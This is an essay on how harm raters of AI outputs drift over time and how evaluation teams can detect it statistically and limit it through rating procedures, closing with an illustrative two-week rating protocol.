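
Suppose a model's average rating rises by 0.4 points between two rounds of evaluation. If the raters have not changed, the model has improved by 0.4 points. If they have become 0.4 points more lenient, the model has not improved, and if they have become 0.6 points more lenient, it has got worse. More ratings of the same kind would only measure the total rise more precisely. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data from such a design would not show how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the raters.

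Researchers who observe school lessons also have to distinguish changes in the raters from changes in what they rate. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) studied the scores of 458 middle-school teachers over two years and warned that both the teaching and the raters' behavior can change over such a period.

### Scoring old outputs again

The most direct solution is for the raters to rescore some of the old version's outputs while they score the new ones. If the old outputs now average 2.9 instead of 3.2, the raters seem to have become 0.3 points more lenient, and the team can attribute only 0.1 of the 0.4 points to the model. This holds only if the raters have become equally lenient towards the old and new outputs.

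That may not be true, because the raters had seen the old outputs before. Each of these outputs is a hidden repeat, and a changed score on a hidden repeat also has two parts:

change on a hidden repeat = general drift + effect of having seen that output

Raters may give an output a lower score because they have seen it before, as with the headlines about corporate wrongdoing, or repeat their earlier score because they remember it. A hidden repeat can therefore overstate or understate how much a rater's judgment of new outputs has changed.

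To separate general drift from the effect of having seen the outputs before, a team also needs outputs of known severity that the raters have not seen. It could randomly divide a pool of old outputs in half and have the raters score one half in March and the other in June. The random halves should be about equally severe, so nobody has to settle the correct score of any output. Suppose the March half averaged 3.2 in March and 2.9 when the raters scored it again in June, while the unseen half averages 3.0 in June. General drift accounts for 0.2 points, and having seen the outputs before accounts for the other 0.1. The raters had not seen the new model outputs before either, so the right correction is 0.2, and the model has improved by 0.2 points instead of 0.1.

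Drift may also differ between kinds of output. Habituation should cause this, because it is specific to similar stimuli. Suppose the model's ratings have improved by 0.4 points since March, while the raters have become 0.4 points more lenient towards insults but have not changed on dangerous instructions. If the old outputs were half insults and half dangerous instructions, the average drift on them is 0.2. If a quarter of the new outputs are insults, the drift on them is 0.1, and the model has improved by 0.3 by the raters' March standard. If all of the new outputs are insults, the drift is 0.4 and the model has not improved. A team can account for this by estimating drift separately for each kind of harm and weighting the estimates by each kind's share of the new outputs.

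Teams should also randomly select which outputs to rescore. If they pick only outputs that received a 5, the average score will fall the second time even if the raters' standards haven't changed, because some of the original 5s were too high by chance.

Small samples are another limitation. Zamaraeva and colleagues took their 40 hidden repeats from early in each annotator's batch and mixed them in again later under new identifiers. If a rater's two severity scores for the same output differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, 40 repeats give a standard error of

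1 / √40 ≈ 0.16

The 95% confidence interval is then about ±0.3 points, so a drift of that size in one rater would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging over a dozen raters would make the estimate much more precise but would hide raters who drift in opposite directions.

### Anchor items

An anchor item has an agreed score, so a team can check at any time how far a rater departs from it. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* used a similar method in clinical exams, in which examiners watch medical students perform tasks. The examiners also scored videos of performances, either early or late in the sequence. The same videos received 1.3 points (6.2%) less when scored late, a small effect (d = 0.35). Because the performances were identical, the change must have come from the examiners. The ordinary exam scores showed no significant trend,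 so without the videos the researchers would probably have missed this change.

The examiners became harsher over time, but earlier studies of such exams found both rising and falling scores. The result therefore shows that anchors can detect drift, but we can't use it to predict which way safety raters will drift.

With enough anchors, a team can also place new raters on an old scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labeled for hate speech. They took 70 comments, each with more than 200 sets of human labels, and fixed their hatefulness at the values estimated from those labels. They had nine language models label the same comments and estimated how readily each model called a comment hateful. A safety team could likewise treat its raters in June as new raters and compare them with the same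 people in March.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a separate scale from the language models' labels of about 6,000 comments. The comments fell in nearly the same order on this scale as on the human one (a correlation of 0.92), but the models needed much stronger evidence before they labeled a comment as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. Two groups can therefore agree on which items are worse and still differ most on the severe ones, a difference that a single average correction would miss. Human raters may not drift in this pattern.

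Anchors also become less useful over time. If a team uses the same ones every week, they become hidden repeats, and raters may learn to recognize them. Raters may also recognize them by their style once newer models write differently. And an anchor can't show drift in ratings of a kind of harm that didn't exist when the team chose it.

### Random order and mixed batches

Suppose raters become steadily more lenient over a batch, so that their harm scores are accurate at the start and 0.4 points too low by the end. If they score the old version in the first half and the new version in the second, the old version's scores are 0.1 points too low on average and the new version's are 0.3 points too low. This makes the new version look 0.2 points safer compared with the old one than it is. If the team shuffles the two versions together, both averages are 0.2 points too low, but the comparison is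 fair.

Zamaraeva and colleagues make the same point about their labels. They advise against comparing rates across sets labeled at different times, because the annotators' reactions may have changed between sessions. Random order protects comparisons between groups of items better than it protects the absolute rates, and shuffling items within a session can't correct for changes between sessions.

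It does help if the June batch includes old outputs. Raters then judge both versions in the same weeks, and the team can compare the two averages without using the March scores at all. In the example, unseen old outputs average 3.0 and new ones 2.8, a difference of 0.2. This figure is still uncertain. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 200 old outputs and 1,000 new ones give a standard error of

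1.2 × √(1/200 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38, so the improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly as large as the difference in raw scores. If both versions answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt should narrow the interval.

Mixing in old outputs can also affect the judgments the team is trying to measure. If 2% of the 1,000 new outputs and 20% of the 200 old ones are harmful, then 5% of the combined batch is harmful. Raters may then apply a different threshold for harm than they would if they saw only the new outputs.

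### Fresh raters beside experienced ones

A team can also have experienced raters and new raters judge the same outputs in the same week. Any difference between the two groups' ratings can't come from the outputs. The new raters' judgments also give an idea of how an output affects someone who has not seen hundreds like it, which testing only experienced raters can't show.

But the groups contain different people. If individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between ten fresh and ten experienced raters has a standard error of 0.22 points, larger than the drift in the example. With 100 raters in each group, it would be 0.07 points. Following the same raters over time avoids this problem because each person's usual harshness cancels out.

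Something other than exposure may also explain the difference. Sensitive raters may have quit, leaving an experienced group that was more lenient from the beginning, or the newcomers may have trained on a revised policy. A fairer test would recruit everyone at once, train them together and randomly choose who starts now and who starts in three months. People who drop out during those three months could still make the groups differ.

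### A mixed model for scores

A mixed model combines these comparisons in one equation. It separates a few effects that are the same for everyone, called fixed effects, from differences between individual outputs and raters, which it treats as random draws from a larger population. In essay scoring, according to *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, researchers typically include rater effects in such models and sometimes add effects for the time period. A version for safety ratings could be:

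score = μ + v + a + b + (g + u) × t + h × s + e

The symbols have the following meanings.

- μ is the average score that a new rater gives to the first version's outputs.
- v is the difference between the version in question and the first version, and is what the team wants to know.
- a is how much worse or better this output is than the average for its version.
- b is how much harsher or milder this rater is than the average rater at the start.
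- t is the position, meaning the number of outputs the rater has already scored, in hundreds.
- g is the average change in score per 100 outputs, and u is how far this rater's change departs from that average.
- s is 1 if the rater has seen this very output before and 0 if not, and h is the effect of having seen it.
- e is the remaining error, such as a momentary lapse.

If g is −0.01, the average rater's scores fall by 0.2 points over 2,000 outputs. The table shows what each design can identify.

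| Design | What the team can estimate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version first, new version later | Total change | v and drift between the batches |
| The same, with hidden repeats | Change on familiar outputs | Drift and h |
| The same, with repeats and unseen old outputs | v, drift and h | Any drift that differs between kinds of output |
| Both versions shuffled into one batch | v and drift within the batch | Nothing within the batch, but earlier drift stays unknown |
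| Fresh and experienced raters on the same outputs | Difference between the groups | Drift and b, unless chance decides who starts first |

Software may produce estimates of v and g even when the raters scored every old output before every new one, by extending the trend within each batch across the gap between them. Suppose scores stay level within each batch but fall by 0.3 points after a month's break and a change of instructions. The estimate of g would be about zero, and the whole 0.3 would be counted in v as a change in the model. A straight-line trend may also be wrong, since the text-message study found that most of the change came with the first few views.

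### Rasch models with a time term

Averages treat the step from 1 to 2 on a severity scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though raters may find the top category much harder to use. A many-facet Rasch model avoids this assumption by estimating how readily raters choose each score over the one below it. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes several versions for exams. With a single severity question and without a scaling constant, the simplest version with a time term becomes:

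log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − β_rater − β_time − d_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the harmfulness of the output. β_rater is the rater's general reluctance to give high scores, β_time is the average reluctance of all raters in that session or week, and d_k is the difficulty of the step from k−1 to k. Exam researchers call β "severity" because an examiner who gives low marks is severe. That term would be misleading here because a rater who gives low scores on a harm scale is lenient.

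Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an output a 3 or a 4. If β_time rises by 0.5, the odds of a 4 over a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.61. Among the rater's 3s and 4s, the share of 4s falls from 50% to 38%.

A single β_time shows only the average drift. Uto also describes models with a separate value for each rater at each time, which can reveal a rater who grows harsher while the others grow more lenient. Another version adds a value for each exam question. A safety team could adapt this to let drift differ between kinds of harm. These models need more data because each value is estimated from fewer ratings.

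Uto's model makes better use of sparse data by assuming that a rater's severity this week is close to last week's. A separate parameter for each rater describes how much that person tends to change between periods. The assumption is sensible if drift is gradual, and it matters less as data accumulate. But it doesn't solve the identification problem. If no old outputs appear among the new ones, how much of a change in scores is attributed to the AI model and how much to the raters depends on what the analyst assumed in advance about how much each is likely to change.

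Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add two effects of order. One is an influence of the previous item on the next score, which can differ between raters. The other is a curve for how sharply raters distinguish between items as the sequence goes on, which could reflect learning or fatigue. In a simplified form, with β for the rater's reluctance:

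log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = φ × (θ − β − d_k)

A larger φ means sharper distinctions. For example, one output might be one unit above the line between a 3 and a 4, and another one unit below it. With φ at 1, a rater choosing between those scores gives a 4 to the first output 73% of the time and to the second 27% of the time. If φ falls to 0.5, the figures become 62% and 38%, so the rater tells the outputs apart less well. If β rises by 0.5 instead, they become 62% and 18%, and the rater is simply more severe. φ and β play much the same roles as d′ and c.

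To use such a model, a team has to record the order in which each rater saw the outputs, and it needs raters who scored some of the same outputs. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a Rasch model to 15 raters' 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the sources. They warn that if one group of raters scores only items that nobody else scores, the data become weakly linked and the estimates unreliable. Most of their raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, but they still could not estimate a version of the model with a term for the source and had to fit a separate model for each source.

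### The two-phase harm study

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the harmfulness of eight model releases in two phases. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with images. In the first phase, 17 raters gave 47,408 ratings to responses from four models. In the second, 12 raters gave 34,848 ratings to responses from four newer models from the same companies. All eight models are now out of date, but the design is still a useful example because it controls some sources of change well and leaves others uncontrolled.

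The table gives figures calculated from the published counts of ratings, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

| Older and newer model | Ratings above 1 | Ratings of 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19.2% to 26.6% | 5.2% to 1.4% | 1.49 to 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 10.7% to 19.1% | 1.8% to 1.5% | 1.21 to 1.33 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62.4% to 54.9% | 22.5% to 13.6% | 2.76 to 2.41 |
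| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 38.6% to 33.9% | 12.7% to 8.7% | 2.03 to 1.88 |

Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Prompt difficulty can't explain this, because the prompts were the same in both phases. The raters did not know which model had written a response, so a company's reputation is unlikely to have influenced them much. Their workloads were also similar, with each rater scoring about 2,790 responses on average in the first phase and all 2,904 in the second.

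Comparisons between models in the same phase are the strongest part of the study, since nearly every rater scored all four. The same people rated Pixtral 12B as clearly more harmful than GPT-4o, for example. These comparisons would be less reliable if raters finished one model before starting the next, and Ford and colleagues don't report the order. Each request appeared both as text and with an image, and four models answered both versions, so a rater could see eight responses to essentially the same request. Whichever model usually came last would have been scored when raters were most habituated.

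Comparisons between the phases are much weaker. The statistical analysis includes 29 raters, the total of 17 in one phase and 12 in the other, so apparently nobody worked on both. Ford and colleagues also don't describe giving any first-phase responses to the second group. Without shared raters or responses, a difference between the two groups of raters would look like a change in the models.

The reported uncertainty reflects part of this problem. The standard error is about 0.06 for most comparisons within the first phase and 0.24 for comparisons across phases, on the model's logarithmic scale. Individual raters differed with a standard deviation of 0.60, so chance differences between groups of 17 and 12 would produce a standard error of about

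0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23

Nearly all of the extra uncertainty therefore comes from who happened to be in each group. But this calculation assumes that both groups came from the same population and followed the same standard, so it doesn't allow for new training, a different interpretation of "harmful" or changes in public attitudes over months. The statistical model also did not fully converge, so these figures are approximate.

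One group being uniformly harsher or more lenient can't explain all the results, because ratings above 1 should then have moved in the same direction for all four model families. They rose for two and fell for two, so either some models changed relative to others, or the groups reacted differently to different kinds of response. The kinds of response did change a great deal. In the first phase, 63% of ratings for GPT-4o marked the response as a stock refusal, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-5. A stock refusal is easy to call harmless, but raters may disagree about whether a longer, cautious answer is mildly harmful.

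Ratings of 5 fell in all four families. The newer models may have produced fewer extreme responses, or the second group of raters may have been more reluctant to use the top of the scale. The GPT results could also partly reflect a different use of the scale. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14% while the highest ratings fell, so attacks seem more successful even though the mean score is slightly lower. Because the two groups didn't rate any of the same responses, we can't tell how much of this change came from GPT-5.

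Rescoring some of the old responses would have answered much of the question. Having the 12 later raters also score 300 randomly chosen first-phase responses, mixed in with the new ones, would have added only 3,600 ratings, or about 10% of their work. None of them would have seen those responses before, so the analysis would not have needed to correct for repetition.

### The first reaction or the hundredth

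These methods can show that a rater has changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. A team can compare two versions using any stable standard, but the choice of standard can affect the result. In the example with a quarter of insults, the model improved by 0.3 points by the raters' March standard but by only 0.2 by their June standard. The new version improved mainly by producing fewer insults, which the raters had come to take less seriously by June.

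A rater's later judgments can be better than their first reactions, as when a rater learns that a type of chemical recipe doesn't work, or when the mammogram specialists recalled fewer healthy women late in a session. A team therefore needs a standard from outside the rating process to call a change in a rater a distortion.

The right standard depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures how much damage a set of instructions could do, chemists or security experts can test whether the instructions work. If it measures how frightening a threat is, the best judges are probably people who are not used to reading threats. Suppose a rater's scores for a chemical recipe and a threat both fall from 4.5 to 3.8 over several months. If the chemists' assessment of the recipe corresponds to a 3.6, the rater's later score is more accurate than the earlier one. If people reading the threat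 for the first time give it a 4.6, the rater's later score is less accurate. For an irritating phrase that users see every day, the hundredth reaction may be more useful than the first.

A whole group of raters can drift together, so agreement among them is not an independent check on drift. It also doesn't show that they use the scale sensibly. Sachdeva and Boudol found fairly high agreement among their nine language models about whether comments called for violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the steps between the answers were out of order, so a stronger answer did not always require a more hateful comment.

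Sachdeva and Boudol also ask who sets the scale. Their scale came from thousands of human annotators, which suits a question about how people perceive hate speech. The same method would be a poor way to decide whether a poison recipe works, because a thousand people without training in chemistry can all be wrong.

A team can also use an outside standard to test whether experience has made its raters better, by comparing their d′ with that of fresh raters. Some standards, such as whether a recipe works, stay valid from year to year, but a panel of ordinary users needs renewing because its members may grow used to chatbots' habits just as raters do.

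## Rating procedures that reduce the distortion

Keeping raters steady is better than correcting the figures for drift afterwards. Researchers and employers recommend many ways to do this but have run controlled tests of only a few. Those tests covered breaks from office and laboratory tasks, feedback on boxes drawn around faces, and ways of ranking texts by sentiment. None measured whether safety ratings stayed stable.

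The remedies also act on different processes. A break may restore a tired rater but do little for one who has come to interpret "harassment" too narrowly. Some remedies also interfere with each other.

### Session limits and breaks

A cap on daily hours mainly addresses fatigue, and it also reduces how much disturbing material one person sees. The team that built Aya, a multilingual language model, limited annotators to four hours a day on potentially harmful content and let them opt out at any time, according to *Aya Model* (2024). *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey with practical advice, recommends at most three hours. In the *STEMTOX* (2025) project, annotators received 50 memes a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. These limits exist to protect annotators' health, and they aren't evidence that annotators label worse in the fourth hour than in the third.

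In Zhang and colleagues' survey of content workers, worse sleep correlated with more weekly exposure (0.36) and with more hours worked without a break (0.43). About 45% of respondents worked more than four hours a day without interruption. These correlations are some reason to limit continuous work as well as weekly exposure, although the most demanding jobs may also have been stressful in other ways.

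A daily cap can't prevent changes that happen early in a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the hate-speech labels from Kern's experiment by each tweet's position in its batch. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, though habituation would produce the same pattern. The trend is also less certain than its small p-values suggest, because everyone who labeled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. The 44,550 labels therefore come from only 3,000 tweet placements, and milder tweets may have appeared later in their batches by chance.

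Short breaks reduce fatigue more reliably than they improve performance. Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 participants in 22 samples. Breaks reduced fatigue by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35). The estimated gain in performance was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37. The gain was 0.56 on clerical tasks, but that figure comes from two studies. On demanding cognitive tasks, the estimate was slightly negative (−0.09). Judging a long chatbot reply against a policy is probably closer to the cognitive tasks.

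Longer breaks were associated with better performance, by about 0.07 standard deviations per extra minute. This estimate comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may explain it. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from draining work. A rater who feels refreshed after five minutes may therefore be no more accurate than before the break.

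Breaks can also be too long. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* describes restart costs, the performance people lose when they return to a task after a long interval. The activity during a break seems to matter less, since rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally in *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes experiments by Dai and colleagues in which occasional games and cartoons kept crowd workers at a task for longer, which would help a team that is losing raters. The workers also became faster, but the quality of their work stayed the same.

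People paid per item lose money whenever they rest. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, advise paying for time instead of setting quotas, and paid the people who reviewed red-team conversations at least $20 an hour. Their aim was to limit stress, but hourly pay also removes one incentive to skim.

### Rotation and mixed queues

Rotation moves people between kinds of work. Ganguli and colleagues recommended that participants alternate between their tasks and less harmful ones. Pendse and colleagues advise managers to give each red-teamer a variety of projects, an idea borrowed from social work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on people who supervise AI agents, also lists rotation as a remedy. These are all recommendations, but in principle rotation should relieve boredom, and time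 away from insults should let a rater's reaction to them recover.

Rotating red-teamers loses context. When someone who has spent three days on one weakness moves off it, their replacement has to relearn which approaches nearly worked. One worker whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed divided red-teaming among coworkers according to their strengths, which a strict rota would prevent. Alternating between harmful and harmless material within a person's own field loses less context than, for example, moving a chemist to hate speech.

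Mixing topics within a queue is a milder form of rotation. A rater will probably react less strongly to an insult after reading forty in a row than after reading forty spread over two days among medical advice, scams and harmless replies. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI outputs. The drawback is that raters have to keep switching between sets of rules.

The evidence on item order is better. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied crowd workers who scored machine translations in batches of 100. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order and so tended to make the same error. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the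 errors differ between workers and largely average out.

Giving each rater a different order makes individual raters harder to compare. If one rater reads a threat at the start of the day and another reads it after two hours of worse ones, their disagreement partly reflects the order. A team that wants to know which raters are harsher can start everyone on the same short set in the same order, then shuffle the remaining items separately for each rater.

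Mixing severities also means that raters can't predict when the worst items will appear. Ganguli and colleagues clearly warned people about the content they might see. A team can give this kind of warning at the start of the day and keep the random order, but if it warned raters before each severe item, they would know what score to give. Varied warning screens slowed habituation to app permissions, but they have no good equivalent here because a team can't reword the outputs it is trying to measure.

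### Known items with feedback

A team can mix outputs with agreed labels into a rater's queue and show the label after the rater judges each one. This could counter inattention, because any item might be a test. It could also correct a shifting standard, because the rater sees where their judgments differ from the agreed labels.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested this against several other remedies in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Crowd workers drew a box around every face in photographs that contained between 1 and 14 faces. Accuracy was the average overlap between their boxes and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, with each missed face scored as 0.

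| Procedure | Accuracy | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 | 183 |
| Known items with feedback | 75.5 | 168 |
| Photographs split into small tasks | 71.7 | 614 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 | 227 |
| Small base pay plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 | 243 |
| Workers add to one another's boxes in turn | 55.6 | 164 |

Only feedback improved on the ordinary task, and it didn't slow people down. A more elaborate version, which adjusted how often known items appeared and added warnings and bonuses, produced results 7.5% more accurate than those from the ordinary task. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards worked better than doing either alone.

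The experiment is weaker evidence for safety ratings than these figures suggest. Hettiachchi and colleagues measured how accuracy fell as photographs became more crowded, not as workers tired or got used to the material. A face also has a definite outline, whereas experts may disagree about whether a reply is manipulative. In reviewing earlier research, Hettiachchi and colleagues also note that feedback can bias people towards the examples a team chooses.

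Choosing the mix of known items is also difficult for safety ratings. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study by Le and colleagues in which an even spread of labels worked best. But if half the known items are harmful and only 2% of the real ones are, raters may come to expect far more harm than there is, much as retraining with many targets lowers people's threshold for reporting one. If only 2% of the known items are harmful, raters will see too few harmful examples to learn from, and feedback on rare targets tends to raise the threshold.

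Known items also increase a rater's exposure. One rule of thumb is to use the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so a rater who scores 600 outputs needs about 24 known items. The study by Le and colleagues used one for every four ordinary items, which would mean 150 for the same rater. If half of the known items are harmful, the rater reads an extra 12 or 75 harmful outputs. Reusing a small pool saves the work of agreeing on new labels, but raters start to recognize the items.

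Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test item with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Raters who fear this may concentrate on spotting the tests.

Items with known correct ratings might be most useful on a rater's first day. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' accuracy stayed consistent over weeks to months, which suggests that choosing good raters early may achieve more than correcting poor ones later. This is somewhat reassuring for long projects, but a rater's threshold for calling an output harmful can shift while overall accuracy hardly changes.

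### Written anchors and direct comparison

Written anchors describe what each point on a scale means and are meant to stop raters' standards from gradually shifting. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) describes how annotators may change their interpretation of a given range of the scale after seeing more examples. On a scale for rating threats, a 2 might be "hostile, but mentions no harm", a 3 "hints at harm to a particular person" and a 4 "states the harm plainly", each with an example.

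Anchors might also limit the effect of fading anger, since repetition had less influence, or none, when Effron's participants reasoned about their judgments. But this is an inference from a study of headlines, and written definitions don't guarantee stable ratings. Beck's annotators had read definitions and examples of hateful and offensive tweets and could reopen the definitions at any time, yet they applied both labels less often as the batch went on. In Levari's experiment, people's standards shifted even when they were warned that the mix would change. Anchors are therefore a sensible precaution, but their effect on drift is unknown. They also need updating when a model fails in an unforeseen way, and each update makes new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones.

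Direct comparison avoids the need for fixed points on a scale. The simplest form shows two outputs and asks which is more harmful. Comparing each of 3,000 outputs with every other would take about 4.5 million judgments, so researchers often use best-worst scaling instead. A rater sees four outputs and picks the most and the least harmful, which settles five of the six possible pairs. The only pair left open is the two outputs in the middle. Each output's score is

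score = (times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / times shown

An output that raters pick as most harmful in five of eight sets and as least harmful in one scores (5 − 1) / 8, or 0.5.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods for judging how positive or negative texts were. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores, especially with about five or fewer annotations per item. Reliability was measured by how well two halves of the annotations agreed. This doesn't test resistance to habituation, because both halves could contain the same drift.

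One of the method's two serious drawbacks for safety work is the amount of reading. According to *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), reliable scores require about twice as many sets of four as there are items. For 3,000 outputs, that means 6,000 sets and 24,000 readings, compared with 6,000 readings if two people score every output on an ordinary scale. Each harmful output would be read eight times instead of twice.

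The other drawback is that the scores are relative. Every set has one "most harmful" and one "least harmful" output, so if all outputs appear equally often, the average score is always zero, and a model that became much safer overall would get the same average. To compare two versions, evaluators therefore have to put outputs from both into the same sets, and even then the scores can't show how many outputs are dangerous enough to block a release. Repetition can also influence choices, as when Effron and Raj's participants chose to share more of the headlines they had already seen.

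Best-worst scaling is most useful for a small group of borderline outputs, where raters struggle to use a rating scale consistently. For 100 outputs, it would take about 200 sets.

### First reactions and separate scales

A single severity score mixes several reactions, so one remedy is to ask raters separately how surprising the output was, how alarming it was to read, and how severe the harm would be under the policy. Raters answer the first two questions immediately after reading and score severity only after checking the written anchors.

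If a rater's alarm falls from 80 to 60 out of 100 over two weeks while severity scores for comparable outputs stay level, the rater has habituated without becoming more lenient. If both fall, the team has reason to check the labels for drift.

This procedure is also only a recommendation. The most similar item in the list by Mitchell and colleagues is to have people record their own view before they see an AI agent's suggestion, which keeps the suggestion from influencing them. That step would be useful wherever software shows raters an automatic harm score. But writing down a first reaction may also influence the rating, because a person who has just reported little alarm may hesitate to call the output severe.

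Mathur and colleagues offer limited evidence for using several scales. In another of their datasets, people rated news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and overall tone. Among competent workers, the score for one headline had no detectable influence on the score for the next, perhaps because six other ratings came in between. The dataset was small, so a modest influence could have gone undetected.

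Extra questions take time and can change the answers. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, putting both labels on one screen lowered the number of harmful labels and changed which tweets the majority called offensive. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.63 to 0.66 between the one-screen version and the other four, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. A team that adds a surprise scale halfway through an evaluation could therefore mistake the effect of the new form for a change in the model. To avoid this, the team has to settle the questions and their order before the first rating.

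### Fresh raters and automatic screening

A team could work around habituation by sending its most important outputs, such as those that might delay a release, to fresh raters who haven't read hundreds like them. There don't seem to be any controlled tests of such panels. Fresh panels are easiest to justify for rating threats, cruelty and manipulation.

For technical harms, choosing fresh raters means giving up expertise. A newcomer may be alarmed by a poison recipe that doesn't work but untroubled by a dull paragraph containing the one step an attacker lacked. New raters may also flag more harmless outputs, as mammogram specialists did at the start of their sessions. The supply of fresh raters is also limited, because each one stops being fresh after a few long sessions.

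Automatic screening uses software to clear obviously harmless outputs before raters see them. This should reduce fatigue, but it also raises the share of harmful outputs among those left to rate. Suppose 150 of 3,000 outputs, or 5%, are harmful. If the software clears 80% of the harmless outputs and wrongly clears 4% of the harmful ones, raters receive 570 harmless outputs and 144 harmful ones. They have 76% less to read, but the harmful share rises to 20%, so they see about four times as much harmful material per hour. As a result, they may apply a different threshold for harm than they did to an earlier, unscreened set.

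If the team checks a random 200 of the 2,286 outputs that the software cleared, it has a 58% chance of finding none of the six harmful ones. Screening is safer when the team cares mainly about common failures than when a single missed output could be disastrous. The screening rule has to stay the same when the team compares versions.

### An illustrative two-week protocol

The following plan is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole, and its numbers are reasonable but not known to be optimal. A team wants to compare two versions of a chatbot. Other people have already written 1,500 red-team prompts and collected each version's answer to every prompt, for a total of 3,000 outputs. Twelve people will rate these outputs over ten working days, spending about two minutes on each.

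**Allocation.** The team randomly picks eight core raters and four members of a fresh panel. Every output gets a score from one core rater, and a random 1,800 get a second score from another. That makes 4,800 scores, or 600 per core rater. In this main round, nobody rates both answers to the same prompt, and each person rates equal numbers of outputs from the two versions.

| Days | Each core rater | Each fresh-panel member |
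|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, then 20 baseline outputs | Training, then the same 20 outputs |
| 2 to 5 | 75 new outputs and 5 known items a day | Other work, without harmful content |
| 6 to 9 | 75 new outputs, 5 known items and 10 hidden repeats a day | Other work, without harmful content |
| 10 | Discussion of disputed cases | 75 outputs |

All 12 people see the baseline outputs in the same order, so the team can compare how harshly each person rates. Each core rater then sees outputs in a separate random order that mixes versions, topics and severities. Long conversations are not split. The hidden repeats are outputs that the same rater scored on day 2 or 3. The team does not use automatic screening, because eight people can manage the full set.

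On the first screen of the rating form, the rater reports surprise and alarm. On the second, the rater checks the written anchors, gives a severity score from 1 to 5 and names the rule that applies. If the danger depends on a technical fact, an outside specialist checks it. The form doesn't change during the two weeks.

**Breaks.** Core raters read for at most three hours a day, in blocks of about half an hour with ten minutes' rest after each and an hour off in the middle. They spend the remaining hours on harmless work in the same field, such as rating helpfulness, so they rotate without losing their knowledge of the policy. The team pays them by the hour.

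Each rater gets 40 items whose correct labels are already known, and half of these are harmful. Raters get feedback during training, but afterwards they aren't told how they did on the known items unless they have to pause. Regular feedback might improve accuracy, but it could also shift raters' threshold for calling an item harmful partway through the comparison.

A fresh panel scores 300 outputs, 10% of the total, without seeing earlier scores. Of the 300, 200 are a random sample that the core raters score on days 8 and 9. The other 100 are high-stakes cases, those with the highest scores or the largest disagreements. When the panel and core scores for a high-stakes case differ by two points or more, three people use the anchors to settle the score.

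**Stopping rules.** Every two days, the team checks each rater's last five harmful known items. Anyone who missed two or more of them stops rating for the day, reviews the missed items with feedback and resumes the next morning. A rater who still catches 90% of harmful outputs has an 8% chance of failing a given check, so the team should expect two or three unnecessary pauses among the 32 checks. A rater who has dropped to 60% has a 66% chance of failing.

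The team also asks about well-being after the first 100 outputs, as Welbl and colleagues did, and then at the end of each day. Anyone can stop without losing pay, and the team moves people to harmless work if they report a much worse effect than usual two days in a row. If people drop out, the team extends the schedule instead of lengthening anyone's day.

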